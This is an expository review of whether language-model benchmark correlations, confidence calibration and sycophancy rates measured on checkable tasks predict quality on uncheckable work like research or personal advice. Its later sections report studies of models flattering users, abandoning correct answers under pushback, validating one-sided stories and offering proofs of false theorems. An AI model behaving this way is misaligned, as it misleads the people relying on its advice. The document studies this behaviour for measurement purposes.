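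When every pair of *K* tests correlates at *r*, the first factor's share of the variation (in a closely related method, principal component analysis) is

[1 + (*K* − 1)*r*] / *K*.

If every pair of 12 tests correlates at *r* = 0.8, a general factor explains 82% of the variation. A general factor that explains about 80% of the variation is therefore mostly another way of reporting that the tests correlate at about 0.8, and the two figures shouldn't count as separate evidence.

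In people, correlations between mental tests average about 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in scores, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023). Ilić and Gignac looked for the same pattern in language models. They started with 3,862 models shared on Hugging Face and discarded near copies, which left 591. The models' scores on 12 tests were positively correlated and yielded a general factor. The average correlation was 0.73, according to *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

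*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reached a different answer. It examined 29 models on 27 tasks, which correlated at 0.56 on average, and found that three factors accounted for 82% of the variation: comprehension, reasoning, and language modeling (predicting the next word). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (*r* = 0.44) but worse at language modeling (*r* = −0.50), so a change in training that improves one ability may harm another. With so few models, the three-factor description fitted the data rather poorly.

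Ruan and colleagues (2024) used the pattern for forecasting. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes their "observational scaling laws", which reduce a model's benchmark scores to a few capability numbers and use those to predict its performance on a new task. Kearns tested the approach by withholding each of 19 reasoning tasks in turn, fitting the prediction to the lowest 80% of scores on it, and predicting the top 20%. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.47, compared with 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. The error on the scores used for fitting was 0.91, so the predictions were worse for stronger models. The error also varied widely by task. It was 0.09 for questions about a table of penguins and 10.1 for questions about sequences of events.

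### Newer models

The general factor also appears in recent models. Zhu analyzed a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, using the 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 chosen tests. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so some models appear twice. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used data from the same firm and also found one factor.

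| | Models | Tests | Share of variation from the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

These studies calculate the share in different ways, so small differences mean little. The 33% is especially hard to compare with the rest because Burnell and colleagues adjusted their three factors to make them easier to interpret, which spreads the variation more evenly among them.

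Studies agree less on how many smaller factors exist. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) attributes almost 70% of the variation to one factor but finds that up to three are larger than chance would produce. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which covers 60 models and 44 tasks, splits broad abilities such as reasoning into several distinct skills. Zhu points out that the number depends on both the data and the researchers' rule for keeping factors.

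Krakauer suggests that the general factor has been weakening. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024. It accounted for only 64% among models released from September 2024 on, when developers began to train models for extended reasoning. The second figure is based on four models, too few to establish a trend, and Zhu's figure of 79% in mid-2026 is not evidence of a collapse.

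Krakauer also removed the general factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative. Subtracting what five tests share forces the remainders to roughly cancel out, which by itself would produce an average correlation of about −0.25. Krakauer's average was −0.24, so the average alone is not evidence that models trade one ability for another. The individual correlations are more informative. Hard mathematics and hard science questions were still positively correlated (0.59), while school arithmetic and hard science questions were strongly negatively correlated (−0.80).

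### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, relies on the general factor to put models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks. The method appears in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*. The model's expected score is

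1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *α* is 1, a model two units above that difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it should score 27%. A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Because the benchmarks share many models, the index can compare two models that never took the same test.

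Epoch AI also reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The index's correlations with individual benchmarks have a median of 0.90 and a low of 0.46, though this comparison is partly circular because the index is calculated from those benchmarks.

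To convert an ECI score into an error rate on a task, one needs the task's *D* and *α*, and estimating them requires marked results on that task. A company could therefore know a model's ECI exactly and still not know whether its research advice is wrong 10% or 70% of the time.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for only about half of the variation in benchmark scores. A second component, which barely exceeds what chance would produce, separates models that are good at operating software from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. Five Claude models from Anthropic score highest on it, hence "Claudiness", and OpenAI models score lowest. Epoch thinks this pattern probably results from what Anthropic chose to work on.

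### What a correlation of 0.8 is worth

A correlation of 0.8 sounds high, but it leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose that models' error rates on a checkable test correlate at 0.8 with their error rates on research advice, and that on both kinds of task the rates have a standard deviation, a measure of the spread between models, of 10 percentage points. The best straight-line prediction of a model's error rate on advice then misses by a standard deviation of

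10 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 6 points.

If the prediction errors follow a bell curve, 95% of models fall within about 12 percentage points of the prediction. A model with a predicted error rate of 30% could have a true rate as low as 18% or as high as 42%. Halving that range would require a correlation of about 0.95.

Even this assumes that someone knows where to center the prediction, which is at

*ȳ* + *r*(*s*ᵧ/*s*ₓ)(*x* − *x̄*).

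Here *x* is the model's error rate on the checkable test, *x̄* and *ȳ* are the average error rates of all models on the test and on advice, and *s*ₓ and *s*ᵧ are the spreads of those error rates. If every model's error rate on advice were 25 points higher, *ȳ* would rise by 25 points and the correlation would still be 0.8. Nobody knows *ȳ* or *s*ᵧ for uncheckable work, so we can't calculate a model's error rate on it from a correlation estimated on other tests.

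A correlation is more useful for ranking models, provided their scores are far enough apart. If two models differ by 10 points on the checkable test, the better one has about an 83% chance of also being better at advice. If they differ by 2 points, as leading models often do, the chance is only about 57%.

The correlation also shrinks when the models are similar. If the relation between test and advice stays the same but the models' error rates on the test have a spread of only 3 points, the correlation drops from 0.8 to about 0.37. Epoch notes that some of the benchmarks behind its own figures cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one. The published correlations are therefore less useful to a buyer choosing among this year's models than their size suggests.

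Zhu withheld each of four "economic" tests, which stand in for paid professional work, and predicted a model's score from its average on the other 11 tests. This explained 77% of the variation in scores for models left out of the fitting. The typical error was 0.47 standard deviations, so if the standard deviation between models is 10 points, the 95% range is about 9 points either way. Using three factors instead of the average narrowed that range only to about 8.5 points either way. These predictions are fairly good, but Zhu needed other models' scores on the withheld test to make them.

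### Accuracy on the line

The correlation is much tighter for image classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on images like those in their training data with their accuracy on images from elsewhere. Plotted against each other, the two accuracies often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For ImageNet, a widely used set of labeled photographs, and a later re-creation of it, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation across 219 models. For satellite images from different years, it accounted for 98.4% across 162 models. The theoretical bound in section 2 allows much more scatter.

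The line relating models' accuracy on familiar data to their accuracy on new data is straight if the scale stretches out values near 0 and 100%, but the two accuracies usually aren't equal. Suppose the shift to new data lowers every model by half a unit on that scale. Models with error rates of 5%, 10% and 20% on familiar data would then have error rates of about 13%, 22% and 37% on the new data. The models keep the same ranking and the size of an improvement becomes predictable, but researchers can't predict the error rates themselves without knowing the line. To find it, they need to score at least a few models against correct answers on the new data.

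Using the line to predict a new model's accuracy also requires knowing that the model will fall on it. On photographs from wildlife cameras, Miller and colleagues found that models first trained on ImageNet followed one line and models trained from scratch followed another. On tissue samples, the models hardly formed a line. Models that were 95% accurate at detecting tumors in samples from familiar hospitals ranged from 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy on samples from a new hospital.

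Later work found cases where the relation reverses, so that the models that do best on familiar data do worst on new data. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) documented such reversals in real-world data in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, together with features irrelevant to the task, can cause these reversals.

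Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data can be more accurate on a new dataset overall but less accurate on subsets of it. They trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a new hospital system. Accuracy on familiar and new data correlated at 0.86 across all the new X-rays, but at −0.60 in a subset of 55,000 (77%).

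An invented example with 100 X-rays shows how a model can be more accurate overall but less accurate on a subset containing more than three quarters of the cases. The model that is better on familiar data gets 60 of the 77 X-rays in the subset right, and the other model gets 63. On the remaining 23, the better model gets 21 right and the other gets 12. The better model therefore gets 81 right overall, and the other gets 75.

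Salaudeen and colleagues used an optimization program to search for subsets with this property, so the 77% doesn't measure how often a reversal would occur in an ordinary sample. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets. But the reversal also held for models that weren't used to choose the subset, and the subset contained more patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lung. In a set of drawings used to test object recognition, they found clear reversals only in subsets containing less than a tenth of the images.

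*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the linear correlation is common because most test sets leave out the changes that would weaken it. For example, a wildlife classifier may learn to associate an animal with daylight, which doesn't hurt its accuracy until someone tests it on photographs taken at night. If so, the correlation partly reflects how researchers choose their tests. For language models, the shift from checked to unchecked work could easily be one of the changes that weaken it, since a habit that helps a model pass automatic checks may be useless or harmful where there are none.

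### Why scores rise together

The correlations' implications for uncheckable work depend on their cause. One cause is model size, since larger models do better on nearly everything. When Kearns removed the effect of size, the average rank correlation between the 19 reasoning tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Release date has a similar effect. In Krakauer's data, removing the time trend lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71. In Zhu's, it lowered the main factor's share of what the tests have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few models the drop could be due to chance. Zhu also warns that the time trend includes real improvement, so removing it removes some of the ability the tests are meant to measure.

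A correlation due to model size could well extend to uncheckable work, if larger models are also better at that, but one due to developers' training targets might not. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so anything that raises it helps everywhere. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Epoch notes that benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but it counts Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

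In the deep world, a company that wants research advice should get better advice as models improve at mathematics and coding. In the contingent world, it gets better advice only if the developer has also trained the model to give advice, which is harder without an automatic check. Correlations among tests that developers have worked on would then be weak evidence about performance on tasks they have neglected.

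Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) lists the cause of the correlations as an open question, but it gives some evidence of transfer. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch has not disclosed and that developers are unlikely to have trained on. They also do nearly as well at rebuilding large programs in rare programming languages as in common ones. These tasks also have checkable answers, and Epoch considers it less clear whether transfer extends to tasks that are harder to verify.

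Contamination, where a model has seen test questions or answers during training, can also raise several scores at once. It seems to distort score levels more than rankings. Zhu reports that removing the benchmarks suspected of contamination from a price index based on benchmark scores barely changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998). However, it changed the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

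### Tests without an answer key

The main objection to relying on these correlations is that almost every test in the datasets has answers that can be checked. Factor analysis can detect an ability only if some of the tests require it. If sound judgement about research strategy were a separate ability, a set of mathematics, coding and science tests would yield the same general factor whether or not models had it. The *ADELE technical blog* similarly attributes the disagreement over the number of factors partly to test collections that don't cover all the relevant abilities.

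Zhu's data offer some evidence that tests marked by judgement correlate with the others too. The best evidence comes from GDPval, a collection of professional tasks on which models are rated using Elo, a system from chess that scores competitors by whom they beat. GDPval correlates positively with all 11 other tests, and Zhu finds that the four economic tests, which include GDPval, correlate with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. But the other three economic tests involve work with software tools, where a program can check the result, and the 77% of variation that Zhu could predict is an average over all four. Zhu also used scores on the other three economic tests to help predict each one, and cautions that the results don't show whether the scores predict independently assessed professional work.

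Results on summarization give weaker support. Burnell and colleagues included two tests of summarizing news articles, a task with no single right answer. Both tests belonged mainly to the comprehension factor, and the fitted factors imply a correlation of only about 0.4 between each of them and a test of school arithmetic. At that correlation, the 95% range in the earlier example would be about 18 points either way. But the language models tested are old, and the factor model fit the data poorly.

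User votes are a doubtful substitute for expert marks. They record which answer people liked, so a sycophantic model can score well without being accurate. Kearns also cites evidence that companies' selective reporting has distorted Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on such votes.

Expert marks have the opposite problem, since disagreement among experts can hide a real relation. If two panels' scores for the same models' work would correlate at only 0.6, even a perfect measure of the models' ability could correlate with one panel's scores at no more than √0.6, or about 0.77. A correlation of 0.5 between a reliable automatic test and the panel's marks would then suggest an underlying correlation of about 0.65. Shared biases can instead inflate the correlation. If experts and an automatic test both favor long, confident answers, models that write that way will score higher on both than their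 accuracy warrants. Separating these effects requires marking the same work with both experts and an automatic test, as the studies in Section 5 do.

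## Calibration and sycophancy across domains

A company that doesn't know how often a model's advice is wrong could still make good use of it if the model reported low confidence in its doubtful answers and didn't simply agree with whoever was asking. Both habits seem to depend less on the subject than accuracy does. A doctor who admits she is unsure about a rare disease will probably also admit she is unsure about tax law, and a model might behave the same way. If so, calibration and sycophancy measured on checkable tasks would predict calibration and sycophancy on uncheckable ones, even where accuracy on the first doesn't predict accuracy on the second.

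### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort *N* answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σᵢ (*n*ᵢ/*N*) × |*p*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in bin *i*, *p*ᵢ the share that are right and *c*ᵢ their average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 geography questions and 100 law questions, all at 90% confidence. If 90 of the geography answers are right, its ECE in geography is 0. If 70 of the law answers are right, its ECE in law is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. For a model to stay calibrated in a domain where it is less accurate, its confidence has to drop by as much as its accuracy.

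A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help anyone find its errors. If it got 70 of 100 law answers right and gave each one 70% confidence, its ECE would be 0, but a lawyer could not use those figures to find the 30 wrong answers. Researchers also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if the model has the same confidence in every answer and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out that adjusting confidence without changing the order of the answers leaves the AUROC unchanged. A model can therefore rank its answers well in a new domain while its confidence percentages are badly wrong.

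### Whether confidence drops with accuracy

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used way to measure a model's confidence. The model proposes an answer, the researcher asks it whether that answer is true, and the probability it assigns to the word "True" is its confidence (as described in Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026, *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*). Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before attempting an answer, whether they would answer a question correctly. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the predictions there were poorly calibrated.

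Yeom and colleagues used the "True" method on ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Calibration was poor, with an average ECE between 0.27 and 0.37 on the three benchmarks, and it was worst on a multiple-choice exam. The models were least accurate on TriviaQA, but their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best there. Accuracy on a benchmark therefore did not reliably predict the quality of the confidence figures on it.

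The confidence a model states in words can differ greatly from the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared the two. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question, the paper's five main models got 16–29% of answers right, and their average stated confidence was 60–78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.286 to 0.582 higher for stated confidence than for answer probabilities. For Llama-3.2-3B, which was right 23% of the time, the ECE was 0.085 for answer probabilities and 0.625 for stated confidence.

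On four easier tests, the difference between the two ECEs was usually near zero or negative, though sometimes positive. Judging from the MMLU-Pro figures, the models stated roughly 85% confidence or more even when they were usually wrong. A model that reports about 90% confidence on every task will look well calibrated on a test where it gets 90% right and badly overconfident on a hard one. These models are small (under 8 billion parameters), so the size of the effect may be different in leading systems.

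Larger models do much better on easy questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. The models got 91% and 92% right, and their stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.029 and 0.048. Both were usually more confident when right than when wrong (AUROC above 0.93), so the low ECE did not come from reporting 90% for everything. But they made only nine and eight errors, too few to measure calibration precisely.

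Marking errors also affected the result. Accuracy appeared to be 86% and 88% before Meyer and colleagues corrected mistakes in the answer key and the automatic matching. If the key marks a right answer wrong and the model was sure of it, the model looks overconfident. The researchers also asked for confidence in the same answers in two equivalent ways, and between 4% and 9% of the answers moved from one side of an 80% threshold to the other. A company that sends everything below 80% to a human reviewer would therefore review a somewhat different set of answers depending on the phrasing.

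Meyer and colleagues also asked DeepSeek Flash for 100 short claims about 20 people, each with a confidence figure, and checked them against Wikipedia. The articles supported 83 claims, contradicted five and did not settle the other 12. Average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones. Across those 88 claims, average confidence was about 91%, close to the accuracy of 94%. But accuracy across all 100 claims could be anywhere from 83%, if none of the unsettled claims were true, to 95%, if all of them were. Even for simple biographical facts, the calibration figure covers only the claims that someone could check.

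### Correcting confidence in a new domain

A developer who knows that a model is overconfident can correct its confidence figures. The simplest method, temperature scaling, converts each confidence *s* to log-odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), divides by a number *T*, and converts back. With *T* = 2.6, a confidence of 90% becomes 70%, 99% becomes 85%, and 50% stays the same. That would correct the model's confidence about law in the earlier example, but would make it underconfident about geography by 20 points. Platt scaling, a more flexible method, multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can also shift every confidence up or down. Both methods need some answers already marked right or wrong to set these numbers.

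Afrin and Shihab tested whether a correction to a model's stated confidence, fitted in one domain, works in another. Each model acted as a judge, reading another model's answer and stating the probability that it was correct. The answers came from eight domains, including mathematics, code, summaries and trivia. The researchers fitted a correction in each domain and applied it in each of the others, which gave 448 transfers for their eight main judges and 1,176 in all. They measured the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and the average before correction was 0.414.

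| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Transfers where it made things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, fitted in one other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted in one other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted in all seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 16 marked answers from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

Temperature scaling probably transfers better because it can only make a model more or less confident overall. Platt scaling can also shift confidence toward the model's accuracy in the domain where it was fitted. In a fifth of the fits, it would make the judge report nearly the same confidence for every answer, close to its average accuracy in that domain.

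Better judges gained less from calibration corrections fitted in another domain. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted this way worsened the Brier score on average and in 55% of transfers. It also hurt a leading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the same method fitted on 16 answers from the new domain helped and did no harm in any transfer. With only 40 answers per domain, no single transfer result is reliable, and the evidence on leading models comes from Claude alone.

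Other studies differ on how well corrections transfer. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), Platt scaling fitted on any one of three datasets improved calibration on all three. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports that confidence learned on mathematics generalized to factual questions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes, which are small predictors that read a model's internal activity. It found that training them on one kind of question, such as factual recall, logic or mathematics, brought no consistent gain on another.

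*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) suggests why the results differ. Corrections fitted on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, improved calibration on the harder GSMHard, but corrections fitted on GSMHard generally made calibration on GSM8K worse. If models are overconfident on both sets, and more so on GSMHard, then the GSM8K correction lowers confidence on GSMHard by too little but still helps, while the GSMHard correction lowers confidence on GSM8K by too much. This would also explain why imported corrections hurt the stronger judges, whose raw figures needed less correcting.

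On that reading, a correction fitted on checkable work would help with harder uncheckable work but leave some overconfidence. Afrin and Shihab prove that no correction is guaranteed to work in a new domain without either marked answers from that domain or assumptions about it. Suppose all the answers there look alike, and either 25% or 75% of them are right. No evidence from the old domain distinguishes the two cases, so the corrected confidence must be the same in both, and it will be at least 25 points off in one of them. This is the calibration version of Garg and colleagues' theorem on unlabelled data (section 2).

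Afrin and Shihab also tested whether the difference in accuracy between two domains predicts the harm from Platt scaling. The correlation was only 0.25, with a 95% interval of −0.09 to 0.55, and it was 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Marking 16 answers in the new domain was more useful than any such warning sign, but a company can't do that when the advice is uncheckable.

### Sycophancy on questions with known answers

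*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) did much to establish how to measure sycophancy. A model can drop a correct answer to match the user's opinion, repeat a mistake in the user's question, or change its feedback on a piece of writing to suit the user's stated preference. Researchers can detect only the first two with an answer key. Sharma and colleagues traced part of the problem to training on human approval, because people sometimes prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a correct one.

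Later tests use scripted pressure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines SycEval, in which a user objects to a model's answer in four increasingly forceful ways. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a finding that models in that test abandoned their answer for the user's 58.2% of the time. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites another study in which just asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Neither percentage is an error rate, because switching from a wrong answer to a right one is an improvement.

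In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) avoided this problem by asking models to prove false theorems. They took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions, used a model to turn them into plausible false statements, and had an International Mathematical Olympiad medalist refine or discard the results. One original problem asks for the difference between the largest and smallest possible area of a hexagon. The altered version asks for a proof that the difference is 40, which is false. They counted a response as sycophantic if the model offered a proof without noticing the flaw. Automatic grading matched the researchers' own labels on 95% of 240 sampled responses.

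Petrov and colleagues tested 11 models on 501 problems. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of sycophantic responses, at 28.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest, at 70.1%. These rates depend heavily on the prompt. When they told DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the problem before solving it, its rate dropped by 34 points, to about 36%.

Models also accepted false versions of problems more often when the original was too hard for them. GPT-5 accepted the false version of a proof problem 21% of the time when it could solve the original and 47% of the time when it could not. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 32% and 55%. Much uncheckable work is probably closer to the problems the models could not solve. If so, a rate measured on questions a model finds easy would be too low for that work.

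Even within mathematics, models' sycophancy rates differed between kinds of problem. The benchmark includes both proofs and problems with a single final answer, such as a number. Petrov and colleagues matched the two sets for difficulty and found that most models were more sycophantic on proofs, by up to 22.5 points, but DeepSeek-V3.1 was 18.3 points less sycophantic on them. Across models, the two rates were only weakly correlated, even though an expert can check both kinds of problem.

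It is debatable how much of this is sycophancy and how much is failure to see the flaw. Petrov and colleagues argue for sycophancy because one of the weaker models, Qwen3-4B, tried to disprove the statement in 97.7% of cases when prompted to. This shows that the wording of the prompt determines which side the model argues, but a model that follows any instruction would do the same even if it didn't know which side was right. The higher rates on unsolved problems suggest that lack of ability plays a part. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a newer test, BrokenArXiv, in which models are asked to prove claims that recent research has refuted, which brings the method closer to work that few people can check.

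### Sycophancy in personal and moral advice

Most personal advice can't be checked against a correct answer. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", a sociologist's term for the positive self-image that people try to maintain in front of others. Its test, ELEPHANT, compares models' responses with people's responses to the same questions. In the version published as *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 11 models responded to 3,027 requests for advice. The models validated the user's feelings in 72% of responses, compared with 22% for people. They avoided giving direct guidance in 84%, compared with 21%, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%.

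A model's score is its rate minus a baseline rate (50 points for validation, for example), so it depends on the baseline chosen. Cheng and colleagues had no human responses for 3,777 statements that contained questionable assumptions, and used a baseline of 50%. Models failed to challenge the assumption in 86% of cases, which gives a score of 36 points. If the ideal response always challenged the assumption, the baseline would be 0% and the score would be 86. Without ground truth, researchers have to use their own judgment about how much agreement is too much.

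One part of ELEPHANT tests for sycophancy largely without having to decide who was right. The researchers took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the forum had sided with the poster, then had a model rewrite each story from the other person's point of view. On average, models told both sides that they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. These answers contradict each other only if the two people can't both be blameless, which the test assumes.

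Absolute rates of agreement can mislead. In the 2025 version of the study, Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared only 18% of the posters whom the forum had blamed, while GPT-4o cleared 52%. Gemini looks less sycophantic by this measure, but it also blamed 47% of the posters whom the forum had cleared, while GPT-4o blamed only 5%. Gemini was much quicker to blame posters in general, and it agreed with the forum slightly less often overall (68%, against 72%).

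Politeness can also raise sycophancy scores. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) found that social sycophancy scores correlated at 0.64 with receptiveness, or respectful engagement with another person's view, in responses that told the poster they were in the wrong. A response can acknowledge someone's feelings, disagree with them completely and still get a high score. Models may therefore score higher than people partly because Reddit users are blunt.

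The same model's sycophancy rate can vary greatly depending on how people access it. Klem and Peters gave ELEPHANT questions to four 2026 models through their consumer websites and the programming interfaces that researchers normally use. The websites generally produced more sycophancy. DeepSeek was an exception on the two-sided conflicts, where it cleared both sides in 43% of cases on its website and 82.3% through the programming interface. A rate measured through a programming interface may therefore fail to predict what ordinary users see, even when the questions are identical.

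Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in about 38,000 real conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. Another Claude model graded the responses for unwillingness to disagree, backing down when challenged, and undeserved praise. It found sycophancy in 9% of all conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

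The grader could mark a response down without knowing the right advice. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model agrees that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. That may be true, but the model has heard only one side and has no basis for "definitely". This kind of sycophancy is partly a calibration error, which a reader can sometimes spot without knowing the truth. However, the grader may share Claude's blind spots, and Anthropic checked only a small part of the grader's marks by hand.

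Anthropic considered why Claude was more sycophantic in conversations about relationships. Users pushed back in 21% of them, compared with an average of 15% in other domains, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But if pushback adds nine percentage points to the rate of sycophancy, a six-point increase in pushback would raise that rate by only about half a point. Most of the gap must come from something else, such as pushback having a stronger effect in these conversations or people telling one-sided stories about their partners. An average across subjects would hide a gap of this size.

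### Whether the two forms go together

The 2025 version of the ELEPHANT study states that social sycophancy is not correlated with sycophancy measured against known facts. Cheng and colleagues compared their results with earlier papers but did not calculate a correlation. SycEval had ranked Gemini the most sycophantic model and GPT-4o the least, whereas ELEPHANT found Gemini 1.5 Flash the least sycophantic and GPT-4o among the most. ELEPHANT also found high rates in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral-7B, although another study had found low rates in related models.

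This reversal is weak evidence, because two unrelated tests would rank a given pair of models in opposite orders half the time, and even closely related tests would sometimes do so. The studies also used different model versions, prompts and graders, and Gemini's low score partly reflects its tendency to blame people. The reversal does show that a buyer can't assume the least sycophantic model on factual questions will also be the least sycophantic about personal matters. None of the studies described here runs both kinds of test on the same large set of models and calculates the correlation, which would answer the question directly.

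Some researchers look for a shared cause inside the models. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) compared three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. The modes were hard to distinguish from the text of the responses, but a simple classifier could separate them perfectly using the model's internal activity. They conclude that sycophancy is a family of separate mechanisms. If so, a developer could more easily reduce one form while leaving another intact. However, the classifier's success doesn't prove that the mechanisms are independent, because it could be detecting differences between the situations.

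There is also some evidence of a connection. Pushback raises the sycophancy rate in Claude's personal conversations, just as it makes models abandon factual answers. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), which covers 8,830 responses from Gemini models, sycophancy and untruthfulness scores correlated at 0.40. But a single judge gave both scores at once, and 94% of the untruthfulness scores were at the minimum, so the judge may have marked bad responses down on both. The correlation is also between responses, not between models, so it could exist even if the models most sycophantic about facts were not the most sycophantic about advice.

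Sycophancy may carry over more easily between similar kinds of conversation. In one experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one in personal and moral conversations. They rated the highly sycophantic one as more sycophantic overall, but the difference was larger in moral conversations. So the ranking can stay the same while the gap changes, as in the three-model example in section 1.

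### General capability and training

If more capable models were better calibrated and less sycophantic in every domain, progress on ordinary benchmarks would be enough to predict improvement in both. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that, across dozens of models, many safety benchmark scores correlated strongly with a measure of capability much like the general factor in section 3. A developer could therefore report progress on safety when its model had only become more capable.

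Whether more capable models are better calibrated depends on the measure. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.24. One that is right 95% of the time and always states 100% scores 0.05 on both. The more capable model is worse calibrated but has a much better Brier score, because that score also rewards accuracy. In Afrin and Shihab's data, the average Brier score improved from 0.414 for the small judges to 0.299 for the 7–9 billion parameter judges and 0.232 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but this alone doesn't show that the stronger judges were better calibrated.

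Capability seems to matter more for sycophancy in mathematics. In BrokenMath, models that solved more of the original problems were usually less sycophantic (a correlation of −0.68). DeepSeek-V3.1 is the main exception, and without it the correlation would be about −0.88. Much of this relationship could be because models that are better at mathematics are more likely to detect that a theorem is false.

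*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found the opposite pattern within individual models, which tended to be more sycophantic in the languages where they were more accurate. It compared only six languages, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model will be least sycophantic in the subjects it knows best.

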